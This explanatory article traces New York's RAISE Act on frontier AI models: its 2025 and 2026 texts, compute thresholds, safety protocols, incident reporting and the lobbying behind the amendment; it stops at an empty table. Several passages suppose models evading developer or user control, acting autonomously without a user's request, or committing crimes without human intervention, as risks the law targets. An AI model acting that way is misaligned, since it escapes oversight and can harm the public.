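# New York's RAISE Act: from limits on deploying AI models to disclosure of safety frameworks

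## Background: the law, its subject and its two versions

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It deals with rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing serious crimes with no human directing it. Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored it. Bores later ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change most of it.

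The law has two versions. The legislature passed the first, the "2025 text", in June 2025, and Hochul signed it in December. It required developers to put safeguards in place and forbade them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed a second bill, which replaces the 2025 text with the "2026 text". This version requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework of their own design and follow it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

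California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its strict requirements would apply to "even the most basic functions" of large models, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). That law relies mainly on disclosure, and it became the model for New York's 2026 text.

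### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Both versions apply to "frontier models", the large general-purpose systems at the leading edge of the field. Route Fifty gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples in September 2025. The legal test is the amount of computing used in training, the process of adjusting a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until it produces useful output. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the replacement bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S8828 both set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand machines, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need to run continuously for a little under four months to reach it.

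The two versions share that threshold but otherwise define covered models differently. In the 2025 text, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The 2026 text has no price test, but it covers only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would presumably fall outside this definition, however much computing went into it. The 2026 text also specifies that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on an existing model, count toward the computing total. A developer that spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on a first training run and 0.3 × 10^26 on later rounds therefore exceeds the threshold.

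Legislators are concerned about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. They chose computing power as a stand-in because a developer knows roughly how much it plans to use, and models that took more computing to train have tended to be more capable. The threshold thus allows the law to apply to a company early. Under the 2026 text, a person who has only begun to train a frontier model already counts as a "frontier developer".

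The number is a crude measure of danger, because the law covers harmless models above it and misses capable ones below it. Developers can get a capable model cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The 2025 text covered distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the new definition leaves them out. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. The figure in the statute stays fixed as methods improve, although the office that will administer the law can recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028.

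The 2026 text opens with a list of findings that explains why legislators singled out these models. They record a "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks unless developers build them with diligence and reasonable precaution, but they do not assert that any existing model is so dangerous. They also note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers give information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public. The sponsors were blunter when the governor signed the bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes's office, they named bioweapons and automated crime as risks. They also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of an expert panel from 30 countries, on AI-enabled hacking and the possibility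 that society loses control of general-purpose AI.

Most companies that use AI have no duties under the act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a business that only licenses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A hospital that runs its appointment system on a commercial chatbot, for example, has no duties under the act. Both versions reserve their main duties for large developers, but they define "large" differently. The 2025 text set a threshold of $100 million in total spending on computing for frontier models, while the 2026 text sets one of $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, including affiliates' revenue. A young company with ample funding but few customers could therefore be large under the 2025 text but not under the 2026 text.

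### Conduct rules and disclosure rules

The two versions rely on different kinds of legal duty. A conduct rule requires or forbids an action. For example, a law New York adopted in 2025 forbids child care facilities to use infant walkers (New York State Assembly, *New Laws Taking Effect*, 2026), and an operator who discloses their use still breaks the law. A disclosure rule requires people only to publish or report information and leaves the underlying decision to them. Another New York law adopted in 2025, which MultiState lists among the year's AI laws, requires advertisements to disclose the use of a synthetic performer, a computer-generated figure that passes for a human, but advertisers may still use one.

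Officials have to prove different things under the two kinds of rule. Under a conduct rule, an official must show that the behavior fell short of what the law demands, which is easy with infant walkers but much harder when the law demands something like "reasonable" care. Under a disclosure rule, the official checks whether the document exists, covers what it should and is true. Any pressure to behave better then has to come from the document's readers, such as customers, investors, journalists and legislators. According to the findings in the 2026 text, this transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

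Gounardes defended the bill in the language of conduct rules. "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" he asked in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). The comparison explains the bill's purpose better than its mechanism. A seatbelt law names the part that a manufacturer must fit, but the 2025 text called for "appropriate safeguards" without specifying what those would be for a given model.

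Both versions combine disclosure requirements with rules about conduct. Under the 2025 text, developers would also have had to publish a safety protocol and report incidents. Under the 2026 text, they must also comply with the framework they publish, which restricts their conduct even though they write the framework themselves. The versions differ in who decides how much risk is too much. The 2025 text set a limit in general terms, which the attorney general could ask a court to enforce. Under the 2026 text, each large developer sets its own thresholds and explains them.

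### Mitigations

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. The 2025 text's term, "safeguards", means much the same. The law treats mitigations differently depending on when in a model's life cycle developers apply them.

In training, a developer can teach a model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent, or can leave the relevant chemistry out of the training data. At deployment, the developer can control who uses the model and for what, for instance by opening its more advanced biology functions only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. The 2026 text requires developers to publish any general restrictions or conditions on a model's use. Security measures protect the model itself, above all its weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer may keep them on isolated machines and limit the number of employees who can access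 them. The 2026 text requires developers' frameworks to cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights.

These measures depend on one another. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's checks on users, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its deployment controls and has to rely on what it did in training. The right set of measures therefore depends on the model and how it is released, which is one reason a legislature would hesitate to list required measures in a statute. Neither version of the RAISE Act contains such a list. The versions differ over whether the law requires the measures to be good enough, or requires the developer to describe them and follow that description.

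### Chapter amendments

A New York procedure called the chapter amendment allowed Hochul to sign one version of the RAISE Act and have it changed to another. Each bill that a governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws; the RAISE Act is chapter 699 of 2025. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto it, or can sign it on the agreed condition that the legislature will pass a second bill changing the first. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, gives a made-up example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor doesn't want to be seen vetoing the bill, so he signs it in return for a promise that lawmakers will set the limit at $12,000 in the next session.

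The governor, the leaders of the two chambers, the bill's sponsors and their staffs agree on the changes in private. The governor then signs the original bill and issues a memorandum outlining the changes, sometimes without the specifics. In the new year the sponsors introduce the amending bill under a new number. Both chambers vote on it, usually between January and March, and the governor signs it. Until then the original bill is the law. The agreement does not legally bind either side, though Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had stopped or vetoed a chapter amendment.

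Hochul uses the device often. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. That figure combines small corrections with changes of substance, so it does not show how often a governor fundamentally changes a bill. Small corrections are routine. Six of the eleven laws on the Assembly's list for March 2026, including the ban on infant walkers, have an amending chapter from the same year. Hochul's office negotiated a larger change to the LLC Transparency Act of 2023, a bill to reveal who owns the anonymous companies that hold expensive Manhattan property. It had the public database of owners removed, so that only law enforcement and regulators would see the names. Reinvent Albany, which had supported the bill, said it would have preferred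 a veto. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, accepted the amendment rather than a veto, reasoning that legislators can come back for the rest another year.

The amendment to the RAISE Act was a large one. The amending bill repeals the whole article that the first bill added to the general business law and replaces it with a new one. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, described the governor's opening proposal as "a complete rewrite", though legislators won some provisions back before the governor signed.

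### Timeline

New York procedure also contributed to the long gap between the vote and the signature. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the state constitution gives the governor ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the legislature has adjourned, but sets no deadline for the legislature to send it. By custom, the legislature waits until the governor's office asks for the bill. Open States' record of the bill, *S 6953* (2025), shows that it passed both chambers on 12 June and went to Hochul on 9 December.

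| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate |
| 12 June 2025 | The Senate passes it 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the 2025 text |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the amending bill in the Senate |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amending bill, which contains the 2026 text |
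| 1 January 2027 | The 2026 text takes effect |

The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026, but the bill that postponed it did not become law until 27 March. On a literal reading, the limit on deploying dangerous models was in force in New York for eight days, though the Assembly's list of laws taking effect that month does not include it. The closing sections of the amending bill, in the copy on the New York State Senate website, prevent a second such interval. One clause, which took effect at once, moves the starting date of the 2025 text to 1 January 2027, and another repeals that text on the same date.

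In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers still had until that date to register with DIGIT, the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the act.

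## What the 2025 text required: a safety protocol, safeguards and a limit on deployment

The version of the 2025 text that passed, which the New York State Senate printed as S6953-B, is five pages long, and more than half of it is definitions. Nearly all the duties are in one section, titled "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use". Some of them concern transparency, such as publishing a safety and security protocol. The section also contains the rules on safeguards and deployment, which are meant to prevent "critical harm", the text's term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

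Only large developers had these duties. Universities were exempt for academic research, and a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's obligations. The text applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that this scope would create a national standard in practice, since the leading companies all offer their models to New Yorkers.

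### The safety and security protocol

The protocol was a document setting out how a developer would keep its frontier models from causing critical harm. The text listed five things the protocol had to contain.

The first was a description of "reasonable" protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked as planned. A company might describe, for instance, a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. This part covered only the written plan. A separate duty to implement the protocol covered whether the company ran the filter.

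The protocol also had to describe administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, which could include limits on staff access, encryption and locked server rooms. These had to reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse "including by sophisticated actors", which presumably includes foreign intelligence services. They applied to models within the developer's control, so they did not cover copies of weights it had already published.

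Testing came third, and here the text demanded detail. The developer had to explain how it would find out whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how it would test for six ways in which the risk could grow:

- someone misuses the model
- someone modifies it
- someone runs it with more computing power
- it evades the control of its developer or user
- someone combines it with other software
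- someone uses it to create another frontier model

The list matters because a model that is harmless at release can become dangerous later, for example if a customer retrains it or connects it to a program that orders laboratory supplies. Testing only the version the developer sells would not have been enough.

The fourth item, the vaguest, required the protocol to enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the law, which probably meant that staff and outside contractors should be able to work from it. Finally, the developer had to designate senior personnel as responsible for compliance. The duties stayed with the company, and the text set no personal penalty for them.

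### Duties before deployment

Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to implement the protocol, publish it, keep certain records and put appropriate safeguards in place. To "deploy" a model meant either to use it or to make it foreseeably available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition did not limit use to outsiders, so a company whose engineers relied on an unreleased model for everyday office work would have deployed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill and went through it clause by clause, read the word more narrowly, as giving outsiders access.

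The definition of deployment made exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with state or federal law. These exceptions allowed a developer to run its safety tests before it had completed the other steps. Unlike the exception for evaluation, the one for development referred only to "the frontier model". On a literal reading, a company that used one model to write code for its successor was therefore deploying the older model, because the work was for developing a different one.

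A developer could redact the published protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or because state or federal law restricted the information. For example, it could have hidden the exact questions it used to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. It had to send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If those officials asked for more, the developer had to show them the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so it could not withhold a passage just because it contained trade secrets.

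Developers also had to record, "as and when reasonably possible", the specific tests they ran and the results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The text required developers only to keep the records, although Gounardes said in the New York State Senate's press release on the bill's passage that companies would have to publish "risk evaluations". An outside laboratory would have needed the records and access to the model to repeat a test.

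After releasing a model, the developer had to review its protocol each year in light of its models' new capabilities and the industry's best practices, revise it if necessary and publish any material changes. It also had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for the same period as the test records. The text also forbade developers to make knowingly false or materially misleading statements in or about any of these documents.

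### The safeguards duty and the deployment limit

The last duty before deployment was to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The next subdivision contained the deployment limit, which barred a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This limit applied no matter how many safeguards the developer had implemented.

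Suppose a company finds that its new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter and checks customers' identities, but outside testers still extract instructions in an afternoon. Under the safeguards duty, the company could defend itself by showing that these were the best measures available. Under the deployment limit, that defense would fail if the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the company could not deploy the model. Without the deployment limit, the attorney general might have won the same result under the safeguards duty, but only by persuading a court that measures which leave an unreasonable risk are not "appropriate".

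The safeguards requirement and the deployment limit also differed in timing. Developers had to have safeguards in place before deployment, while the limit applied to deployment itself. Because deployment included using a model and making it available, the limit presumably applied for as long as the company offered the service. If someone discovered a way around the safeguards six months after release, the company might have had to withdraw the model. It could not have withdrawn published weights, since other people would already have copies.

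Some summaries made the deployment limit depend on what the developer knew. According to MultiState, the bill would prohibit the release of a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* similarly said that developers must delay a release if evaluations show such a risk. The bill's text contained neither condition. Under its wording, a company that released a model after careless tests found nothing would still have broken the law if the risk was in fact unreasonable. The text did not define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to decide what it meant for a given model.

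The duties about documents and the duties about conduct were separate, so a developer could meet one set while breaching the other. A company that published a thorough protocol, followed it and filed every record would still have violated the deployment limit if it deployed a model that remained too dangerous, and no clause made compliance with the protocol a defense. Another company might have respected the deployment limit by releasing a well-protected model of little danger, but it would still have faced a penalty if it had not published a protocol.

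The duty to implement the protocol connected the two sets, because it obliged a developer to act on its own plan. Bores emphasized this part of the bill in a statement quoted in the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, saying that companies had promised to make safety plans but that no law required that such plans exist, "that they be reasonable, or that they are followed in practice". The protocol clauses addressed all three gaps. The deployment limit went further, because it could block deployment even by a company that had a reasonable plan and followed it.

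Readers disagreed about how important the deployment limit was. Zvi called the measure "centrally a transparency bill", and the press release on its passage listed the protocols, the incident reports and the penalties but left out the deployment limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie also introduced the bill as a set of transparency standards, though it listed the limit separately under "restrictions". *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), by the law firm Hunton, lists the limit first among the obligations. The limit was a single sentence, which supports the transparency reading, but it was the only provision that could keep a finished model off the market after its developer had met all the law's other requirements.

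### Critical harm

The safeguards duty and the deployment limit both depended on the definition of critical harm, which set a minimum of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. That crash would fall below the threshold, while one that killed 110 people would meet it. Bores replied that existing law covered liability after the fact, and that the threshold identified the extreme cases developers had to plan against.

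The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The harm also had to come about through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by an AI model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". If a human did the same thing, it would have to be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The drafters used this comparison because the law has no settled way to attribute a state of mind to software.

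These routes left out some very large harms. If criminals had directed a model step by step through an attack on a bank and stolen $2 billion, the theft would not have been a critical harm, because it would have involved none of the listed kinds of weapon and the model would have acted with meaningful human intervention. The theft could have been a critical harm if the model had planned and carried out the attack on its own.

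When another person inflicted the harm, the text added a three-part causation test. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in causing the harm. The other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The conduct also had to be something that a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

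A chemist might use a model to make a nerve gas that injures 200 people. If the model only repeated what any university textbook contains, the developer could deny that its model was a substantial factor. The condition about probable consequences is harder to apply. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may well expect someone to try to misuse its model, but it could argue that a successful attack was possible, not probable. The attorney general could answer that the required likelihood should depend on how serious the harm is, but the text did not say so.

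The condition about prevention also complicated the deployment limit. That limit applied to the risk of critical harm, and harm from another person's misuse counted only if some design, security measure or protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A developer could therefore argue that the ban did not cover misuse nobody knew how to prevent, although a model open to such misuse is an obvious one to withhold. An opponent could reply that restricting access to the model, or withholding it, is itself a safety protocol. No court had the chance to decide between these readings. Crimes that a model committed on its own did not raise this problem, because the three conditions applied only where a human had intervened.

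### Safety incidents and the 72-hour rule

A developer had to report each "safety incident" affecting a frontier model to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Any known critical harm qualified. So did four kinds of lesser event, provided that they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested
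- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to the weights, or the weights escape
- a technical or administrative control fails critically
- someone uses the model without authorization

The proviso excluded trivial cases of unauthorized use. If an employee's relative borrowed a password to get help with homework, that probably would not be evidence of a risk of catastrophe, whereas a stranger's use of the same password to copy the model's weights probably would be. The reporting duty did not depend on deployment, so it could also have covered the theft of a model still in development.

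The developer had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The report had to give the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short, plain description. Zvi compared the deadline to the usual one for reporting cybersecurity breaches and drafted a two-sentence sample report to show how little work it would take. This is a fair answer to complaints about the report's length, but it does less to address the difficulty of deciding within three days whether a model's strange behavior is evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties.

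### Penalties and injunctions

The attorney general could sue a developer for a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. The text gave this power to the attorney general alone, although Baker McKenzie described the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services as a second enforcer. The text created no private right of action, so members of the public could not sue a developer for violating it. People who were harmed could still bring claims under other laws, and the developer could argue in its defense that someone else was responsible.

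These penalties were small compared with the cost of frontier models. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million, while a company had to spend more than $100 million on computing to count as a large developer. Zvi noted that the fines did not increase with the damage, even if an incident cost billions of dollars.

The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which could order a company to publish a missing protocol or stop deploying a model. For a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, an order to stop deploying it would probably have hurt more than the fine. The attorney general could have acted before a disaster, because deploying a model with an unreasonable risk, or without appropriate safeguards, was already a violation.

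### Changes between the June 2025 prints

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. In New York, each amended version of a bill is called a print and gets a new letter. Open States dates the A print to 3 June 2025 and the B print, which became the 2025 text, to 9 June, three days before both chambers voted.

The A print, in the New York State Senate's copy, required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would see unredacted documents, list any failures to comply and assess whether the senior staff in charge of safety had real authority. The developer then had to publish the report, with redactions. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for audits. The memorandum is dated 9 June, the day the B print appeared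 without the audit requirement. About a week later, according to MultiState, an expert group advising California's government recommended third-party audits in its final report.

The sponsors also removed a section that protected employees. It would have barred companies from silencing or punishing workers who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It would also have covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers, and workers who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000 for each violation. Bores told MultiState that his office believed the state's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of this conduct.

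The A print required a developer to "specify" its protections in the protocol, and the B print required it to "describe" them. The change of verb alone might mean little, since a good description can be specific. But the A print also required the protocol to state its requirements precisely enough for the developer or a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed them. The B print replaced that with the vague clause about enabling the developer or a third party to comply. Together with the loss of the audits, this would have made it harder for outsiders to show that a company had departed from its own plan.

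Causation also became harder to prove. Under the A print, harm done by another person counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The attorney general would have had to show only that the model gave the attacker substantial help. The B print's three conditions also required the harm to be foreseeable and preventable. This partly met an objection that industry groups had raised in a joint letter in May, which the R Street Institute (2025) published. The groups objected that the bill held developers responsible for misuse by third parties, even through applications that other companies had built on the developer's model.

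Most of the smaller changes also narrowed the bill, though the last two in this table widened it.

| Subject | A print, 3 June | B print, 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed by a model | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered if computing cost over $5 million |
| Computing costs that count | Training | The final training run only |
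| Companies training their way to "large developer" status | Shorter protocol due before training | No duty before training |
| Republishing a revised protocol | After any change | After a material change |
| Contracts that shift a developer's liability to customers | Void | No rule |
| Who receives incident reports | Homeland security division | Homeland security division and attorney general |
| Known critical harm as a safety incident | Not listed | Listed |

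These amendments left the wording of the safeguards duty and the deployment limit unchanged. Both still covered less than before, because they depended on the definition of critical harm, which the B print made harder to meet.

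## How the amendments were negotiated, June 2025 to March 2026

After the votes of 12 June 2025, lobbying centered on Governor Hochul, who could sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes.

### Lobbying after passage

The first request was for Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025) sent her *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* on 17 June on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. He objected that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague to follow, and asked her to support federal legislation instead. No state then had a frontier AI law that the industry could offer her as an alternative.

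Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September. AI companies and startups pressed for major changes to the New York bill and suggested that it follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Tech:NYC, which lobbies for New York's technology companies, also wanted a bill closer to California's law. Hochul could grant this request more easily than a request for a veto, because she would still be signing an AI safety law.

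The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...*, published by the AI news site Transformer. In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the group paid for online ads and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Gounardes mocked such warnings, telling the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, that by these accounts the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

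Both sides raised money for Hochul, who was running for reelection in November 2026. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul also traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Unnamed sources told Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill so she could raise money from both sides. Her spokesperson told Transformer that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

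The delay alone is weak evidence for the sources' theory. New York governors usually leave disputed bills until the end of the year, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports that at midday on 9 December, Hochul had 161 bills on her desk and had yet to request five others, including the RAISE Act.

### Spending against Bores

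Bores announced in October that he was running for Congress, which gave the bill's opponents a second way to put pressure on its sponsors. Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, made him a target. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The group's plans became public in November, and an affiliated fund, Think Big, released the first attack ad in the second week of December, more than six months before the primary. The ad said that the RAISE Act would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". By June 2026 the network had spent more than $7.6 million against him.

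One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul. Its first ad came out the same week she proposed rewriting the bill, so the ad probably had little influence on her proposal, but she could have known for weeks that the group planned to make an example of Bores.

### The governor's proposal

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on Tuesday 9 December, and she sent back a marked-up copy the same day. She had replaced the entire text with that of California's law, nearly word for word. Lapowsky and Axios relied on people who had reviewed the document, but Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) was based on the proposed changes themselves, so there is little doubt about what Hochul asked for.

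The evidence that Hochul threatened a veto is weaker. MultiState wrote that she "reportedly" threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature accepted California's text. One of Lapowsky's sources described the message as "Take it or leave it", but neither article quotes Hochul or her staff making the threat. She may not have needed to, since the sponsors knew she could veto the bill.

The proposal left out the deployment limit. Lapowsky pointed out that under the new language a company would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could still release a model that failed them. One of her sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because the large developers already had the same duties in California. New York would mainly have gained the power to punish violations itself.

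Hochul's proposal matched what the industry had been asking for, but this does not prove that she was only passing on its demands. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. Copying SB 53 also let her present the two states as sharing a standard while President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws.

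Supporters of the original bill had little time to respond. On 12 December, a group of New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of the parents had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media.

### The compromise

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an initial stalemate in which Hochul treated her proposal as her best offer and legislators would not accept it. Bores, Gounardes and Hochul reached a deal in the week of 15 December. Hochul signed the bill that Friday, a day before her deadline.

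| Subject | 2025 text | Hochul's proposal | Agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment limit | Yes | No | No |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
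| Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Starts the deadline | Does not start it | Starts the deadline |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and won a higher penalty for repeat violations than California's. They also changed California's wording on safety frameworks, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks rather than how it "approaches" them. This may produce longer documents, but a company can still describe in detail a method that does not work.

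Other gains were new to both states. The New York State Senate's press release on the signing, from Gounardes's office, highlighted an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue its own rules and is funded by fees on developers. Large developers must also file statements identifying their owners. According to the press release, the law "expands access" to incident reports. This can only mean access for other government bodies, because the Senate's copy of the amending bill exempts these reports from the state's freedom of information law.

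In return, the sponsors gave up the deployment limit, the safeguards duty and the coverage of companies with large computing budgets but little revenue. They also gave up most reporting of incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. The 2025 text required a developer to report stolen weights if the theft was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but under the agreed version the theft itself counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Billy Richling, Gounardes's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator's office had seen such a theft as "enough of a red flag" to require a report.

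The sponsors removed a yearly independent audit and protections for whistleblowers from the bill in June, before the legislature voted. Some law firms wrongly list such losses among the effects of the December deal. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, says that the amendments removed both.

### Why the sponsors accepted

The sponsors presented the result as a victory. Bores told City & State that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The press release did not mention the deployment limit. It also described the agreed terms as if they were already in the bill Hochul signed that day, but that bill still contained the limit and the $30 million penalty.

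Gounardes gave a fuller account to the San Francisco Public Press in January. He said that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) during the negotiations. He also said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". He was happy with the outcome but planned to return to the issue. Neither sponsor explained in these statements why they gave up the deployment limit in particular. The most likely reason is that California's approach did not include one, and they preferred a weaker law to a veto.

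Both June votes were well above the two-thirds majority the legislature needs to override a veto. But New York legislators very rarely override a governor, and Democrats would have had to defy the leader of their own party just before an election year.

The industry welcomed the deal. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, though OpenAI said it still preferred a single federal standard.

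### The approval memorandum

Hochul gave her official reasons in approval memorandum no. 76 of 2025, where she wrote that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). NetChoice had made much the same complaint in June. The agreement removed the rules that depended on "unreasonable risk" and on unspecified safeguards. Legislators could instead have answered the complaint by defining the term or listing the safeguards that a model needs.

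The memorandum calls the changes "certain clarifications". A longer passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* sets out what Hochul and the legislature had agreed:

- developers would publish frameworks with "standardized criteria"
- they would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred
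- if an unrelated company had modified the model, the developer's report could describe the limits of what it knew
- a new office would receive the reports

Neither passage mentions the deployment limit. The word "clarifications" also understates the extent of the amendment. By the San Francisco Public Press's count, it runs to 455 lines and is more than twice as long as the law it replaces.

The amending bill has no clause matching the third promise. It lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, and argue in its defense that someone else was responsible for the harm. The omission probably matters little, because the bill does not stop a developer from stating in a report what it does not know.

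### The amending bill in the legislature

Bores's version of the amending bill, A9449, appeared on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session opened. Gounardes's identical version, S8828, followed on 8 January. In his State of the State address that day, Newsom said that New York had "adopted our approach".

In a vote before the bill reached the Senate floor, 19 senators, including Republican leader Robert Ortt, supported it and none opposed it, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026). The later dates come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

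| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
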